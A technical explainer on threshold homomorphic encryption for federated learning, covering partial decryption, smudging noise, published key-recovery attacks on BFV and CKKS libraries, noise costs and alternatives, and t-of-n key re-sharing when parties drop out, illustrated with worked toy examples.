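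The terms $c_1 s_i$ add up to $c_1 s$ because the key is shared additively, and no computer ever holds $s$ itself. The noise is necessary because $c_1$ is public. A party that sent $c_1 s_i$ without it would give away its share, as *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) points out.

### The toy example, continued

The three parties from the earlier example have the secrets 1, −1 and 1, and their collective public key is (−1232, 1234), modulo 10007. They encrypt the updates 3, 5 and 4 with a scale of 100. Party 1 draws $u = 1$ and the errors 1 and 1, so it sends 300 − 1232 + 1 = −931 and 1234 + 1 = 1235. Party 2 draws $u = -1$ and the errors 1 and −1, and party 3 draws $u = 1$ and the errors −2 and 2.

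| Party | Update | First half | Second half | Smudging noise | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −931 | 1235 | 7 | 1243 |
| 2 | 5 | 1733 | −1235 | −5 | −1241 |
| 3 | 4 | −834 | 1236 | 3 | 1239 |
| Sum | 12 | −32 | 1236 | 5 | 1241 |

The server adds the two ciphertext columns and sends out (−32, 1236). Each party multiplies 1236 by its secret and adds its smudging noise. The partial decryptions add up to 1241, and −32 + 1241 = 1209. The nearest multiple of 100 is 1200, so the total is 12. The extra 9 comes from the encryption errors (4) and the smudging noise (5).

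If party 3 sends nothing, the others get −32 + 1243 − 1241 = −30, which isn't even a rough approximation of the total. With real polynomials, the missing term $c_1 s_3$ looks random and hides the total completely. The arithmetic gives no sign of the error. Narasimhan warns that a malformed partial decryption also corrupts the result without any error message, which is why stricter designs require a proof that each one is correct.

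Partial decryptions work only for the ciphertext they were computed from. If the server adds the three values to the first half of party 2's ciphertext instead, it gets 1733 + 1241 = 2974, which rounds to 30, not to party 2's update of 5. Decrypting the total therefore doesn't also decrypt the individual updates, provided the server really sent the parties the total. *HE-OFT* notes that the parties cannot check this by looking at the ciphertext.

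### Exact and approximate results

BFV and CKKS use the same partial decryptions and differ only in the last step, where BFV returns exactly 12 and CKKS returns 12.09. BFV now has to round away the smudging noise as well as the encryption errors. For an n-of-n scheme, the worst-case condition that Hosseini and colleagues derive is

$$N B (2dN + 1) + N B_{\mathrm{smg}} < \frac{\Delta}{2} ,$$

where $B_{\mathrm{smg}}$ is the largest smudging noise a party may draw. The first term covers the error in the sum of N ciphertexts, and the second covers the noise in N partial decryptions. With four parties, $d = 8192$ and $B = 20$, the first term is about 5.2 million, and the noise has to be much larger than that to hide it. If the error exceeds the limit, BFV returns a wrong total. In the toy example, an error of 60 would turn 12 into 13.

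In CKKS, all the smudging noise stays in the decrypted result, and only a larger $\Delta$ reduces its effect. Checri and colleagues argued in 2024 that the large noise would ruin the precision of threshold CKKS and make it less useful than BFV.

Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2024), in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, compared BFV and CKKS for federated averaging and found them about equally good. Model weights are fractions, but BFV encrypts only integers, so a party that wants to keep four decimal places of 0.1234 has to encrypt 1234. Each further digit makes the message larger in BFV and requires a larger $\Delta$ in CKKS. In both schemes, the modulus $q$ has to leave room for the noise and for the digits above it. With 16 clients and 45 bits of precision, BFV needed a 232-bit modulus and CKKS a 238-bit one. With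 32 clients and 60 bits of precision, BFV needed 280 bits and CKKS 259. They attribute the advantage of CKKS at high precision to a rounding error in the usual BFV decryption formula, which a small change to the formula would remove.

Splitting the key did not reduce accuracy in Narasimhan's Cox regression, which used CKKS. The coefficients were within $4.76 \times 10^{-10}$ of the unencrypted fit with a single decrypter, and closer with three key holders.

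Morona-Mínguez and colleagues also timed each step on one processor thread, with 16 clients and a model of 1,638,400 parameters. Each client spent 1.1 seconds encrypting its update and 2.5 seconds on the joint decryption, while the server took a quarter of a second to add the ciphertexts. A partial decryption is half the size of a ciphertext because it is one polynomial instead of two. At their settings, each client would send roughly 98 MB of ciphertext and then 49 MB of partial decryptions per round, compared with 6.6 MB for the same weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers.

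### Decryption with ElGamal

With ElGamal keys, the parties multiply their partial decryptions. In the earlier example with modulus 23, $g = 2$ and the secrets 3, 5 and 7, suppose that the updates add up to 6 and the server has combined the ciphertexts into the pair (4, 8). Each party raises 4 to the power of its secret, which gives 18, 12 and 8. Their product is 3 modulo 23. Dividing 8 by 3 gives 18, which is $2^6$, and the search described earlier finds the total, 6, from 18. The parties need no smudging noise, because with realistically large numbers nobody can feasibly work out a party's secret exponent from its partial decryption.

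That search slowed down the ElGamal system of Zhu and colleagues, even though each client encrypts only one scaling factor per layer of the model. The client sends the rest of the gradient unencrypted, reduced to −1, 0 or 1 for each weight, so the server can see which way many of the weights moved. With 15-bit numbers, the search took between 2.0 and 23.9 seconds per round on average, depending on the model. With 10 bits or fewer, $2^m$ is smaller than the modulus and a computer can read off the exponent directly, but using so few bits cut the accuracy of their image classifier by about one percentage point.

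### Who gets to read the total

Anyone who has $c_0$ and all the partial decryptions can compute the total. The server always has $c_0$, so what it learns depends on who receives the partial decryptions.

The simplest choice is to send the partial decryptions to the server. In the system of Hosseini and colleagues, the server sends out the summed ciphertext, collects the partial decryptions and recovers the total. Each client sends one partial decryption per round, and its size doesn't depend on the number of clients. The server never sees an individual update, but it reads the total in every round and can follow the model as it develops. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues showed that a total can leak training data.

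The clients can also decrypt the total themselves. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server broadcasts the encrypted total and the clients exchange partial decryptions until any of them can recover the model. (The paper's introduction has the server decrypting the result, but the step-by-step protocol leaves this to the clients.) The clients also compute the initial weights from a shared seed, so the server doesn't see the starting model either. The server sees only ciphertexts and some metadata, such as how many examples each client trained on, provided that the partial decryptions travel over channels it cannot read. Otherwise, it could collect them and add its own $c_0$ to decrypt the total.

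Exchanging all the partial decryptions also uses a lot of bandwidth. In the 16-client setting that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues timed, each client would have to download 15 partial decryptions of 49 MB, or about 740 MB per round. An intermediary could add them up and forward only the sum, but if it also has $c_0$, it can read the total.

If only one party needs the result, it can keep its own partial decryption to itself. Suppose party 1 in the toy example is the receiver. Parties 2 and 3 send −1241 and 1239 to the server, which adds them to −32 and gets −34. The pair (−34, 1236) now encrypts the total under party 1's secret alone, so the server cannot decrypt it. Party 1 computes −34 + 1236 × 1 = 1202 and rounds to 12. Mouchet and colleagues used this method for a private lookup, in which one party retrieves an item from another without revealing which item it wants. With 8,000 parties,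 the lookup took 61.7 seconds.

### Re-encrypting the total for a receiver

The receiver may also be someone outside the group, such as a health authority that holds no share of the key. The parties could send it their partial decryptions over private channels, but Mouchet and colleagues offer a method that needs only the receiver's public key $(p_0', p_1')$. In collective key switching, each party in effect encrypts its partial decryption to the receiver. Party $i$ draws a fresh small random $u_i$, smudging noise $\eta_i$ and an ordinary error $e_i$, and publishes

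$$h_{0,i} = c_1 s_i + u_i p_0' + \eta_i, \qquad h_{1,i} = u_i p_1' + e_i .$$

The server adds all the $h_{0,i}$ to $c_0$ to get the first half of a new ciphertext, and sums the $h_{1,i}$ to get the second half. To decrypt, the receiver multiplies the second half by its own secret key $s'$ and adds the first half. The terms with $p_0'$ and $p_1'$ then cancel up to a small error, as in any decryption, leaving $\Delta m$ plus some noise. Each party's message is twice as large as an ordinary partial decryption, but the parties can send it over a public channel, and the server still sees only ciphertexts.

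In federated averaging, every party needs the total to train the next round, so key switching can hide it from the server but not from the parties. Hiding it from the parties requires a different way of training. *Poseidon* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) keeps the model encrypted throughout training, and each party computes on the encrypted weights with its own data. When someone wants a prediction, the parties re-encrypt only the answer to that person's key. This approach adds computing time. A small three-layer network for recognising handwritten digits took 1.4 hours to train among ten parties, and a convolutional network for colour photographs took 175 hours among fifty.

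*HE-OFT* avoids most of that cost because each client trains alone, without encryption, and contributes a single encrypted change to the model's final layer. The server combines these changes without decrypting them. For each query, the clients then re-encrypt only the predicted label to the client that asked, not the scores behind it, because a client that received scores for inputs of its choice could reconstruct the whole final layer from one more query than the layer has input features. The hidden model reached 85 to 96% of the accuracy of a model that all the clients could read, but a single query took 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core.

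## Can partial decryptions give away the secret key?

Partial decryptions can give away the secret key if the smudging noise is too small. Each decryption then reveals something about the error inside the ciphertext, and a party that learns enough errors can solve for the full key. It can then decrypt any individual update whose ciphertext it obtains. Researchers have recovered keys this way from most of the major homomorphic encryption libraries, once from a threshold scheme with five key holders. Large enough noise stops the known attacks but makes the ciphertexts larger.

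### From an error to the key

The summed ciphertext in the toy example is (−32, 1236), and the full secret key is 1. Without smudging noise, the partial decryptions would add up to 1236, and the total before rounding would be −32 + 1236 = 1204. Anyone who sees 1204 can add 32 to get 1236, which must be 1236 times the key, so the key is 1. With smudging noise, the parties see 1209 instead. Adding 32 then gives 1241, and solving $1236\,s = 1241$ modulo 10007 gives 8494, which is not the key.

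With real parameters, the value before rounding is a polynomial with $d$ coefficients. Each coefficient gives one linear equation in the key's $d$ unknown coefficients, so a single decryption without noise can be enough to find the key.

Software usually shows only the decrypted message, but with CKKS this hardly hides the error. If the scale is 100 and a program shows 12.04, someone who knows that the true total is 12 can tell that the error is 4. BFV's rounding hides the error, but in a threshold scheme whoever adds up the partial decryptions sees the value before rounding, which still contains the error.

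An error with a standard deviation of about 3.2 is enough to hide a party's secret during key generation but not during decryption, because decryption exposes a different quantity. Subtracting the known message from the value before rounding leaves the ciphertext's own error plus the smudging noise. For a single ciphertext, the ciphertext's error is $u\,e + e_0 + e_1 s$, which depends on the secret key $s$. This error is too small to wrap around modulo $q$, so an attacker can analyze it with ordinary statistics instead of solving a lattice problem. The party that made the ciphertext also knows $u$, $e_0$ and $e_1$. In her talk *Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption from LWE*, Boudgoust (2024) identified this dependence of the error on the key as the basic problem of threshold decryption.

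### CPA-D security

The usual security standard for homomorphic encryption, CPA security, does not cover this leak because it assumes an attacker who sees only ciphertexts. In *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, Li and Micciancio (2021) proposed a stricter standard, IND-CPA-D, for an attacker who also sees decrypted results. The name is usually shortened to CPA-D, where the D refers to decryption. Cryptographers define the standard as a game between an attacker and a referee.

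1. The referee generates the keys, flips a coin in secret and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker may submit pairs of messages. The referee encrypts the first message of each pair if the coin landed heads and the second if it landed tails, and returns the ciphertext.
3. The attacker may ask the referee to do any calculation on these ciphertexts, and receives the encrypted result.
4. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext from steps 2 and 3, but only if the plaintext should be the same whichever way the coin landed.
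5. The attacker guesses the coin.

A scheme is CPA-D secure if no feasible attacker can guess noticeably better than chance. The attacker cannot decrypt ciphertexts it constructs itself, so it needs no malformed messages. It behaves like a semi-honest party that chooses its inputs and reads the results.

Step 4 gives the attacker new information when the decrypted result differs from the true one, as it always does slightly in CKKS. If the two were the same, the attacker could work out the result itself, because it knows the messages and the calculation. Li and Micciancio recovered CKKS keys within seconds from all the main open-source libraries of the time, among them Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. The attacker only had to see the results of ordinary calculations, such as the mean or variance of a data set. In their example, hospitals upload encrypted records to a cloud service, and an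 investigator from one hospital requests a statistic. The answer alone could reveal the key to all the hospitals' records.

Their result is consistent with the original security proof for CKKS, which concerns an attacker who sees no decryptions. OpenFHE's developers later acknowledged in *Making CKKS More Secure* that CPA security may be too weak for some applications of approximate encryption. Limiting the number of decryptions does not solve the problem in general. Li and Micciancio showed that for any $k$, some schemes stay secure for $k$ decryptions and fail completely at the next one.

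### Why every decrypting party is a possible attacker

With an ordinary key, many applications never give an attacker any decryptions. For example, a hospital that sends encrypted data to a cloud service and decrypts the answer privately has little to fear from CPA-D attacks. In a threshold scheme, however, the key holders receive decrypted results and are not supposed to know the full secret key. Each of them can do everything the attacker in the CPA-D security game can do: encrypt messages under the collective public key, see the server's ciphertexts and take part in decryptions.

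In *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (2024), Cheon, Choe and colleagues proved that any CPA-D attack on an encryption scheme also works on its threshold version, with the same success rate and running time. The attacker doesn't have to control a key holder, as long as it sees the partial decryptions.

The aggregation server is in the same position whenever it learns the decrypted totals, for instance from a published model. Sharing the key in a $t$-of-$n$ scheme doesn't remove the problem, because each of the $t$ parties that decrypt still sees the result.

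### Exact schemes leak too

*On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, 2024) showed that exact schemes such as BFV are vulnerable, although Li and Micciancio had believed them immune because their decrypted results contain no error. BFV decrypts incorrectly once the error exceeds about half of $\Delta$, and the point of failure reveals how large the error was. Adding a ciphertext to itself repeatedly multiplies its error, so an attacker who can request such sums can find that point.

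Checri and colleagues ran the attack on a laptop, using only requests that the CPA-D game allows. They recovered the full key from every library they tried except HElib. The table lists some of their runs.

| Target | Key dimension | Ciphertexts | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFHElib, TFHE | 1,024 | 5,608 | 223,098 | 0.4 s |
| SEAL, BFV | 4,096 | 7,393 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| Lattigo, BFV, one key holder | 4,096 | 9,814 | 1,071,497 | 6 min 40 s |
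| Lattigo, BFV, five key holders | 4,096 | 11,595 | 1,137,984 | 18 min 20 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 16,384 | 32,700 | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |

They summarised the attack as taking a few thousand ciphertexts, up to about a million decryptions and usually less than an hour, although OpenFHE took more of all three. Having five key holders barely made the attack harder, and part of the extra time went into joint decryption, which is slower than decrypting with one key. In that test, Lattigo's threshold mode added smudging noise, but its default standard deviation was 3.2, the same as that of the error in an ordinary ciphertext.

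The attack failed against HElib because the library tracks an upper bound on each ciphertext's error and does not decrypt when that bound is too high, so the attacker never sees a wrong result. Checri and colleagues caution that an attacker might still narrow down the possible errors, which would weaken the key without revealing it.

Cheon and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. Li and Micciancio's proof that exact schemes are safe assumes that decryption practically never fails, which most software does not guarantee. To keep ciphertexts small, many libraries use a formula that assumes the errors of added ciphertexts are independent and partly cancel out. But adding a ciphertext to itself doubles its error, with no cancellation. In one test with typical OpenFHE settings for BFV, the formula gave a failure probability of about $2^{-227}$, but Cheon and colleagues could deliberately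 cause a failure and recover the key.

They also tested TFHE-rs, a library for a scheme that encrypts very small numbers and refreshes its ciphertexts after every operation. With its default settings, about one refresh in $2^{40}$ fails. In a simulation, fewer than 256 failures were enough to recover the key, but waiting for even one real failure would take about 300 years on a single processor thread. More generally, Cheon and colleagues find that when failures are rare, an attacker's advantage in the CPA-D game is roughly the chance of a failure multiplied by the number of decryptions. Making failures rare enough therefore protects an exact scheme from these attacks, but it can't protect CKKS, which has an error in every result.

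### Key recovery during training

In these experiments, the attacker could have any calculation decrypted as often as it liked. Federated learning is more restrictive. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues used 1.6 million weights and 16,384 values per ciphertext, so the parties decrypt 100 ciphertexts per round. Over 250 rounds, as in the Swedish heart disease project, that would be 25,000 decryptions, far fewer than the attack on Lattigo needed, which was about a million.

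This gap protects less than it seems to. Checri and colleagues used only one coefficient of each decrypted polynomial and pointed out that an attacker could use all of them. With CKKS and no smudging noise, an attacker doesn't need wrong results.

Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning*, went on to recover keys during federated learning. They showed that either the server or a single participant can do this with very little effect on training progress or the quality of the final model, so the other parties cannot expect to notice the attack from the model's accuracy. This means federated learning needs CPA-D security in practice, even if everyone trusts the parties to keep their key shares safe.

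Any project that relies on a library should check how much smudging noise it adds. Lattigo let users add none in versions up to 4. Version 5 set a minimum standard deviation of 3.2, with $2^{30}$ suggested in some of its examples. Checri and colleagues tested that version along with OpenFHE 1.1.2 and SEAL 4.1, all current in early 2024. Later releases may have different defaults, but Checri and colleagues recommend that no library make smudging optional in threshold mode.

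### How much noise is enough

Smudging works because a small shift is hard to see in a large random number. Suppose a ciphertext's error is either 0 or 4, and a party adds a random whole number between −5 and 5. If the error is 4, the sum is above 5 in 4 out of 11 cases, and an observer then knows that the error isn't 0. If the party picks a number between −2,000 and 2,000, this happens in only 4 out of 4,001 cases. But this noise can exceed the toy example's scale of 100, so the parties would need a much larger $\Delta$ and modulus to read the total.

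Real schemes use normally distributed noise. If $\sigma_{\mathrm{ct}}$ is the standard deviation of the ciphertext's error, the standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{smg}}$ of each party's smudging noise should satisfy

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{smg}}^2 = 2^{\lambda}\,\sigma_{\mathrm{ct}}^2 .$$

The security parameter $\lambda$ expresses how hard the scheme should be to break, and projects usually choose 128. The noise is then $2^{64}$ times as large as the error. Someone trying to distinguish noise alone from noise plus error has an advantage of roughly 1 in $2^{64}$ for each decrypted value. For 1.6 million weights and 250 rounds, these advantages add up to at most about 1 in 45 billion.

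Every party has to add this much noise, because colluding parties can subtract their own. If all but one party collude, only the remaining party's noise protects the key. The parties also need to know how large the ciphertext's error can get. In federated averaging they can work this out in advance, because the server only adds N fresh ciphertexts.

Noise of a fixed size fails, even if it looks large. With Lattigo's suggested $2^{30}$ and a typical 101-bit modulus, BFV's rounding absorbs errors up to about $2^{84}$, so the noise practically never changes a decrypted result. An attacker can still increase a ciphertext's error by adding the ciphertext to itself, which does not increase the noise. If the result never goes wrong, the original error must have been 0, which gives one exact equation for the key. Checri and colleagues generated 600 ciphertexts in Lattigo and found that 13 had zero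 error in the first coefficient. They estimated that a full attack would need to examine about 50 times as many ciphertexts as before and would still be practical.

Checri and colleagues write in one line of their introduction that the proper variance is independent of $\lambda$, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues repeat the phrase. This is a slip, because both groups use the factor $2^{\lambda}$ in their calculations, and Checri and colleagues explain later in their paper that noise independent of $\lambda$ does not stop the attack.

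### What the noise costs

The noise takes up room in the ciphertext. In the Swedish project, which used CKKS with $\Delta = 2^{40}$, the error in the sum of four ciphertexts would be at most about 5.2 million under a collective key. If each of the four parties added noise $2^{64}$ times as large, the total would be unreadable. To restore the earlier accuracy, the project would have to raise $\Delta$ by the same factor as the noise in the total, to about $2^{106}$. That still fits within the 218 bits available for $d = 8192$, as long as the server only performs additions.

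The moduli of 232 to 280 bits that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues needed at higher precision already include room for this noise at $\lambda = 128$, and they require rings with 16,384 coefficients. With 16 parties, the cryptographic steps for their model of 1,638,400 parameters took 3.9 seconds in total. With 32 parties and 60 bits of precision, they took 8.7 seconds in BFV and 8 in CKKS. These times exclude sending data over a network. A round of training in the Swedish project took about four minutes, so the computing time seems manageable for institutions.

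The overhead is larger for calculations that multiply ciphertexts, because multiplication makes the error grow much faster than addition does. Checri and colleagues estimated the effect for BFV in OpenFHE with five key holders. For one multiplication, the modulus grew from 120 to 153 bits, and each multiplication took 28% longer. For three in a row, the modulus grew from 180 to 258 bits, so the ring had to double in size to stay secure, and a multiplication took 3.2 times as long. For longer calculations, the slowdown reached a factor of 4.3.

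Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest that the smudging noise left in a CKKS total might also protect the training data, as the noise in differential privacy does. The noise seems unlikely to help much at the 45-bit precision they tested, where it changes a weight by less than one part in 30 trillion, far too little to hide one patient's contribution.

### Analysing the noise differently

The factor of $2^{64}$ comes from a demanding way to prove security. The proof compares the real scheme with an imaginary one in which the decrypted value contains only noise and therefore reveals nothing about the key. If an attacker succeeds with probability $Q$ in the imaginary scheme, its success probability $P$ in the real one is at most

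$$P \le Q + \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the statistical distance between the two, which measures how easily anyone could tell them apart. For $P$ to stay negligible, $\delta$ must be negligible too, and this requires enormous noise.

In 2023, Katharina Boudgoust and Peter Scholl used a different measure, the Rényi divergence $R$, which gives

$$P^2 \le R \cdot Q .$$

Here $R$ only has to be a modest constant. If $R = 2$, an attacker who can find the key of the imaginary scheme with probability $2^{-128}$ can find the real key with probability at most about $2^{-63.5}$. The noise then only needs to exceed the error by a moderate factor.

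Boudgoust herself pointed out two drawbacks of this approach. The noise depends on the number of decryptions, so the parties have to limit that number in advance. The inequality also works badly for guessing games such as CPA-D, in which the attacker chooses between two possibilities. An attacker who guesses at random already has $Q = 1/2$, so with $R = 2$ the inequality only bounds $P$ by 1.

Boudgoust and Scholl tried to avoid the second problem by converting security against finding a whole message into security against guessing. Passelègue and Stehlé (2024), in *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, broke that conversion with an attacker that requests an encryption of data taken from the ciphertext it wants to break. After hearing of the flaw, Boudgoust and Scholl restricted their claim to selective security, in which the attacker must name all its requests before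 it sees that ciphertext. Selective security is a weak guarantee for federated learning, where parties compute each new update after seeing the results of earlier rounds.

Passelègue and Stehlé also argue that schemes such as BFV and CKKS generally need noise that grows exponentially with $\lambda$ if the server computes without randomness. Multiplying two ciphertexts produces an error that depends on the messages inside them, so an attacker can choose two calculations with the same result but very different errors, and only very large noise hides the difference. Federated averaging does not multiply ciphertexts, so this argument does not rule out smaller noise there.

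### Letting the server add the noise

In Passelègue and Stehlé's alternative, the server adds most of the noise. After computing the encrypted result, it adds exponentially large noise and then scales the ciphertext down to a much smaller modulus, which also shrinks the noise. The parties decrypt this small ciphertext and add only a little noise of their own, whose size doesn't depend on the number of decryptions. Their partial decryptions are therefore short. The ciphertexts the parties upload would still be large unless they use hybrid encryption like that described earlier.

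The security proof assumes that the server is uncorrupted and that no key holder learns the server's random numbers. In federated learning, assuming an uncorrupted server largely defeats the purpose of splitting the key, though the scheme may suit a project in which a hospital group or public agency runs the server. The scheme is also n-of-n, so decryption requires every key holder.

### Fixing the calculation in advance

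CPA-D security protects the key for every calculation the chosen parameters allow. In 2024, Andreea Alexandru and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, application-aware CPA-D, which protects the key only for the calculations a particular application performs. The parties can then base the noise on the error those calculations produce.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues adopted this definition for federated averaging, where each party encrypts one update per round and the server adds the updates once. They assume that the parties and the server follow these instructions exactly. They kept the factor of $2^{64}$ and only calculated the error more tightly. They leave finding a smaller factor for federated learning to future work.

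The definition no longer covers a server that adds a ciphertext to itself, or two parties that submit related ciphertexts. Cheon and colleagues cite an attack in which Qian Guo and colleagues used related ciphertexts to recover CKKS keys from a system that did add noise during decryption. Its designers had chosen the amount of noise for average errors, but related ciphertexts produced larger errors.

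### Removing the error before anyone sees it

*Ajax* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces smudging with a short joint calculation that removes the error. Suppose the scale is 100, the modulus is 10,000, and the value before rounding is 1204. Each party keeps its additive share of 1204 secret.

1. The error, 4, is the remainder of 1204 after division by 100. Each party takes the remainder of its own share, which gives it a share of the error.
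2. The parties also hold shares of a random number that none of them knows, say 30. They add these shares to their shares of the error and publish the results, which add up to 34. Since the 30 was random, the 34 reveals nothing about the error.
3. Each party uses the 34 and its share of the 30 to subtract the error from its share of 1204. The parties publish these new shares, which add up to exactly 1200.

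The method fails if the sum of the error and the random number exceeds the scale, for example if the random number is 98. This happens 4% of the time in this toy example, but it becomes very rare with a much larger scale.

Hu and colleagues proved the protocol secure for semi-honest parties and outlined an extension to malicious ones. They assume that a majority of all parties are honest during key generation and that at least one participating party is honest during decryption. The protocol needs two rounds of messages per decryption instead of one, plus a preparation phase in which the parties generate the shared random numbers. It offers about 30 bits of statistical security, so the guarantee can fail with a probability of roughly one in a billion.

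In a fast local network, decrypting one ciphertext took 0.9 milliseconds in a 2-of-3 scheme and 4.4 milliseconds in an 11-of-21 scheme, averaged over a batch of 20,000. On a slower wide-area network, the times rose to 5.4 and 42.4 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues designed the protocol for schemes like TFHE, whose ciphertexts typically hold one small number each. At 0.9 milliseconds per number, decrypting a model with 1.6 million weights would take about 25 minutes per round. They say the method also works for BFV and CKKS, which pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, but they didn't measure it with those schemes.

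Ajax's main benefit is that it allows smaller parameters, which speed up complicated calculations on encrypted data. Federated averaging only adds, so it benefits less. Smudging is also simpler, and Hu and colleagues calculated that at the same 30-bit level it would send as much data during decryption as Ajax, in one round instead of two.

### Hiding half of the ciphertext

An attacker needs both halves of a ciphertext to turn its decrypted value into an equation for the key. Bondarchuk, Sirdey and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold (T)FHE without smudging by means of correct threshold additive HE*, therefore keep $c_0$ from the decrypting parties. They encrypt it under Tiresias, a threshold version of Paillier, and the parties finish the decryption under that scheme. Paillier decrypts exactly and has no error that could leak, so the parties don't need smudging noise.

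The security proof assumes that someone randomises the ciphertext before decryption, a step called sanitisation, so that its remaining error doesn't depend on the messages. It also assumes that the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, and that Tiresias is secure. Because Tiresias relies on Paillier, the combined scheme loses the protection against quantum computers that lattices are supposed to provide.

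## What happens when some parties drop out?

In an n-of-n scheme, one missing key holder can stop everyone from reading the total. Re-sharing removes this problem by splitting each party's key share among all the others, so that any t of the n parties can decrypt. It adds little computing time, but it can expose the key. When a decryption fails and the group retries with different members, the parties send several partial decryptions computed from the same key shares. In 2026, cryptographers showed that an attacker can recover the key in the main schemes that work this way.

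### When a party leaves

*SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for collaborative learning, counts any party that leaves the protocol early as a dropout. The damage depends on when the party leaves.

If a party leaves before sending its update, the server adds up the updates it has. The collective public key still works because each ciphertext is complete on its own, so only the averaging needs a correction. Suppose three hospitals hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the training examples, and the one with 20% is missing. The other two multiplied their updates by 0.5 and 0.3, so whoever decrypts the total has to divide it by 0.8.

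Dropouts at this stage cause more trouble for secure aggregation with masks, a common alternative to homomorphic encryption. Each party masks its update with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds up all the contributions. If a party is missing, its masks don't cancel, and the others have to help the server reconstruct them. According to *SoK*, a malicious server can pretend that a party has dropped out, obtain its mask and uncover its update. Some protocols therefore give each party a second mask. A scheme with a collective public key has no such masks to reconstruct.

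If a party leaves after sending its update, the server already has the ciphertext and can include it in the total. *An Efficient Threshold Access-Structure for RLWE-Based Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux, 2023) points out that the server needs no help from the parties while it computes. But in an n-of-n scheme, every party must eventually come back to help decrypt the result.

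When decryption requires every party, a single absent party prevents the total from being decrypted, even if that party sent no update in that round. If each of 20 hospitals is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are online in only 36% of rounds. If any 14 hospitals can decrypt together, too few are online in only about one round in 30,000.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming institutional clients that are always available. If one of them does fail, the rest can wait for it or start again with a new key. Starting again requires every remaining party to encrypt and upload its update a second time. The group must also never decrypt the old total. In the toy example, the total is 12 with party 3 and 8 without it, so anyone who sees both knows that party 3's update is 4.

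### Splitting the shares again

In 2012, Asharov and colleagues suggested a different approach, in which each party shares its secret among the others in advance so they can reconstruct it if that party disappears. This takes an extra round of messages and reveals the missing party's key share to the others. If that party later returns, the group has to renew its key shares or start over.

Mouchet, Bertrand and Hubaux avoid reconstructing any party's share. They start from the n-of-n key generation described earlier, in which party $i$ holds the secret $s_i$ and the full key $s$ is the sum of these secrets. The parties then do the following once.

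1. They assign each party $j$ a different public number $\alpha_j$, usually 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Party $i$ draws a random polynomial of degree $t-1$ whose value at 0 is its secret:

$$S_i(X) = s_i + c_{i,1}X + \dots + c_{i,t-1}X^{t-1} .$$

3. Party $i$ privately sends the value $S_i(\alpha_j)$ to each party $j$.
4. Party $j$ adds up all the pieces it has received and its own piece, which gives its new key share, $\tilde s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(\alpha_j)$.

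As in Pedersen's ElGamal protocol, the sum of all these polynomials is a polynomial whose value at 0 is the full key, and each party now holds one point on it. Any $t$ points determine the polynomial. If $D$ is the decryptor set, which contains $t$ parties, then

$$s = \sum_{j \in D} \ell_j\, \tilde s_j , \qquad \ell_j = \prod_{\substack{k \in D \\ k \neq j}} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_k - \alpha_j} .$$

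The numbers $\ell_j$ are the Lagrange weights. They depend only on which parties belong to $D$, so every party can compute its own. The products $\ell_j \tilde s_j$ add up to $s$, exactly as the original secrets did. Party $j$ can therefore use $\ell_j \tilde s_j$ in place of $s_j$ and send the partial decryption

$$h_j = c_1 \ell_j \tilde s_j + \eta_j ,$$

where $\eta_j$ is its smudging noise. The rest of the decryption works as before, but with $t$ parties instead of $N$. Nobody ever computes $s$ or the secret of an absent party.

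### Two out of three

In the toy example, the three parties hold the secrets 1, −1 and 1, modulo 10007. To let any two of them decrypt, each draws a straight line through its secret. Suppose the slopes are 10, 20 and 30. (Real slopes would be random numbers up to the modulus.)

| | Line | Piece for party 1 | Piece for party 2 | Piece for party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1 + 10X | 11 | 21 | 31 |
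| Party 2 | −1 + 20X | 19 | 39 | 59 |
| Party 3 | 1 + 30X | 31 | 61 | 91 |
| Sum | 1 + 60X | 61 | 121 | 181 |

The new key shares are 61, 121 and 181. Parties 1 and 2 have Lagrange weights 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1, so their weighted shares add up to the full key, 2 × 61 − 121 = 1. Parties 2 and 3 have weights 3 and −2, and their weighted shares give the same key, 3 × 121 − 2 × 181 = 1.

Suppose that party 3 goes offline after the server has added up the updates. The second half of the encrypted total is 1236. Without noise, party 1 would compute 1236 × 122, which is 687 modulo 10007, and party 2 would compute 1236 × (−121), which is 549. These add up to 1236, the same value that all three parties produced before. With smudging noise of 7 and −5, the parties send 694 and 544. Adding both to the first half, −32, gives 1206, which rounds to 1200, so the total is 12, which still includes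 party 3's update.

### Which points the parties can use

The formula for the Lagrange weights divides by the differences between the public numbers. In lattice schemes the modulus is usually a product of several primes, and a number that shares a factor with it has no inverse. Mouchet and colleagues therefore choose whole numbers below the smallest of these primes, so the differences always have inverses. This limits the number of parties, but the primes in current schemes are far larger than any realistic group. Whole numbers also reduce computation, because each party only has to multiply every coefficient of its share by the same number.

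No party may receive the number 0. The value of the summed polynomial at 0 is the full secret key, so a programming error that numbers the parties from 0 would give one of them the whole key. Mouchet and colleagues say that checking for this is critical.

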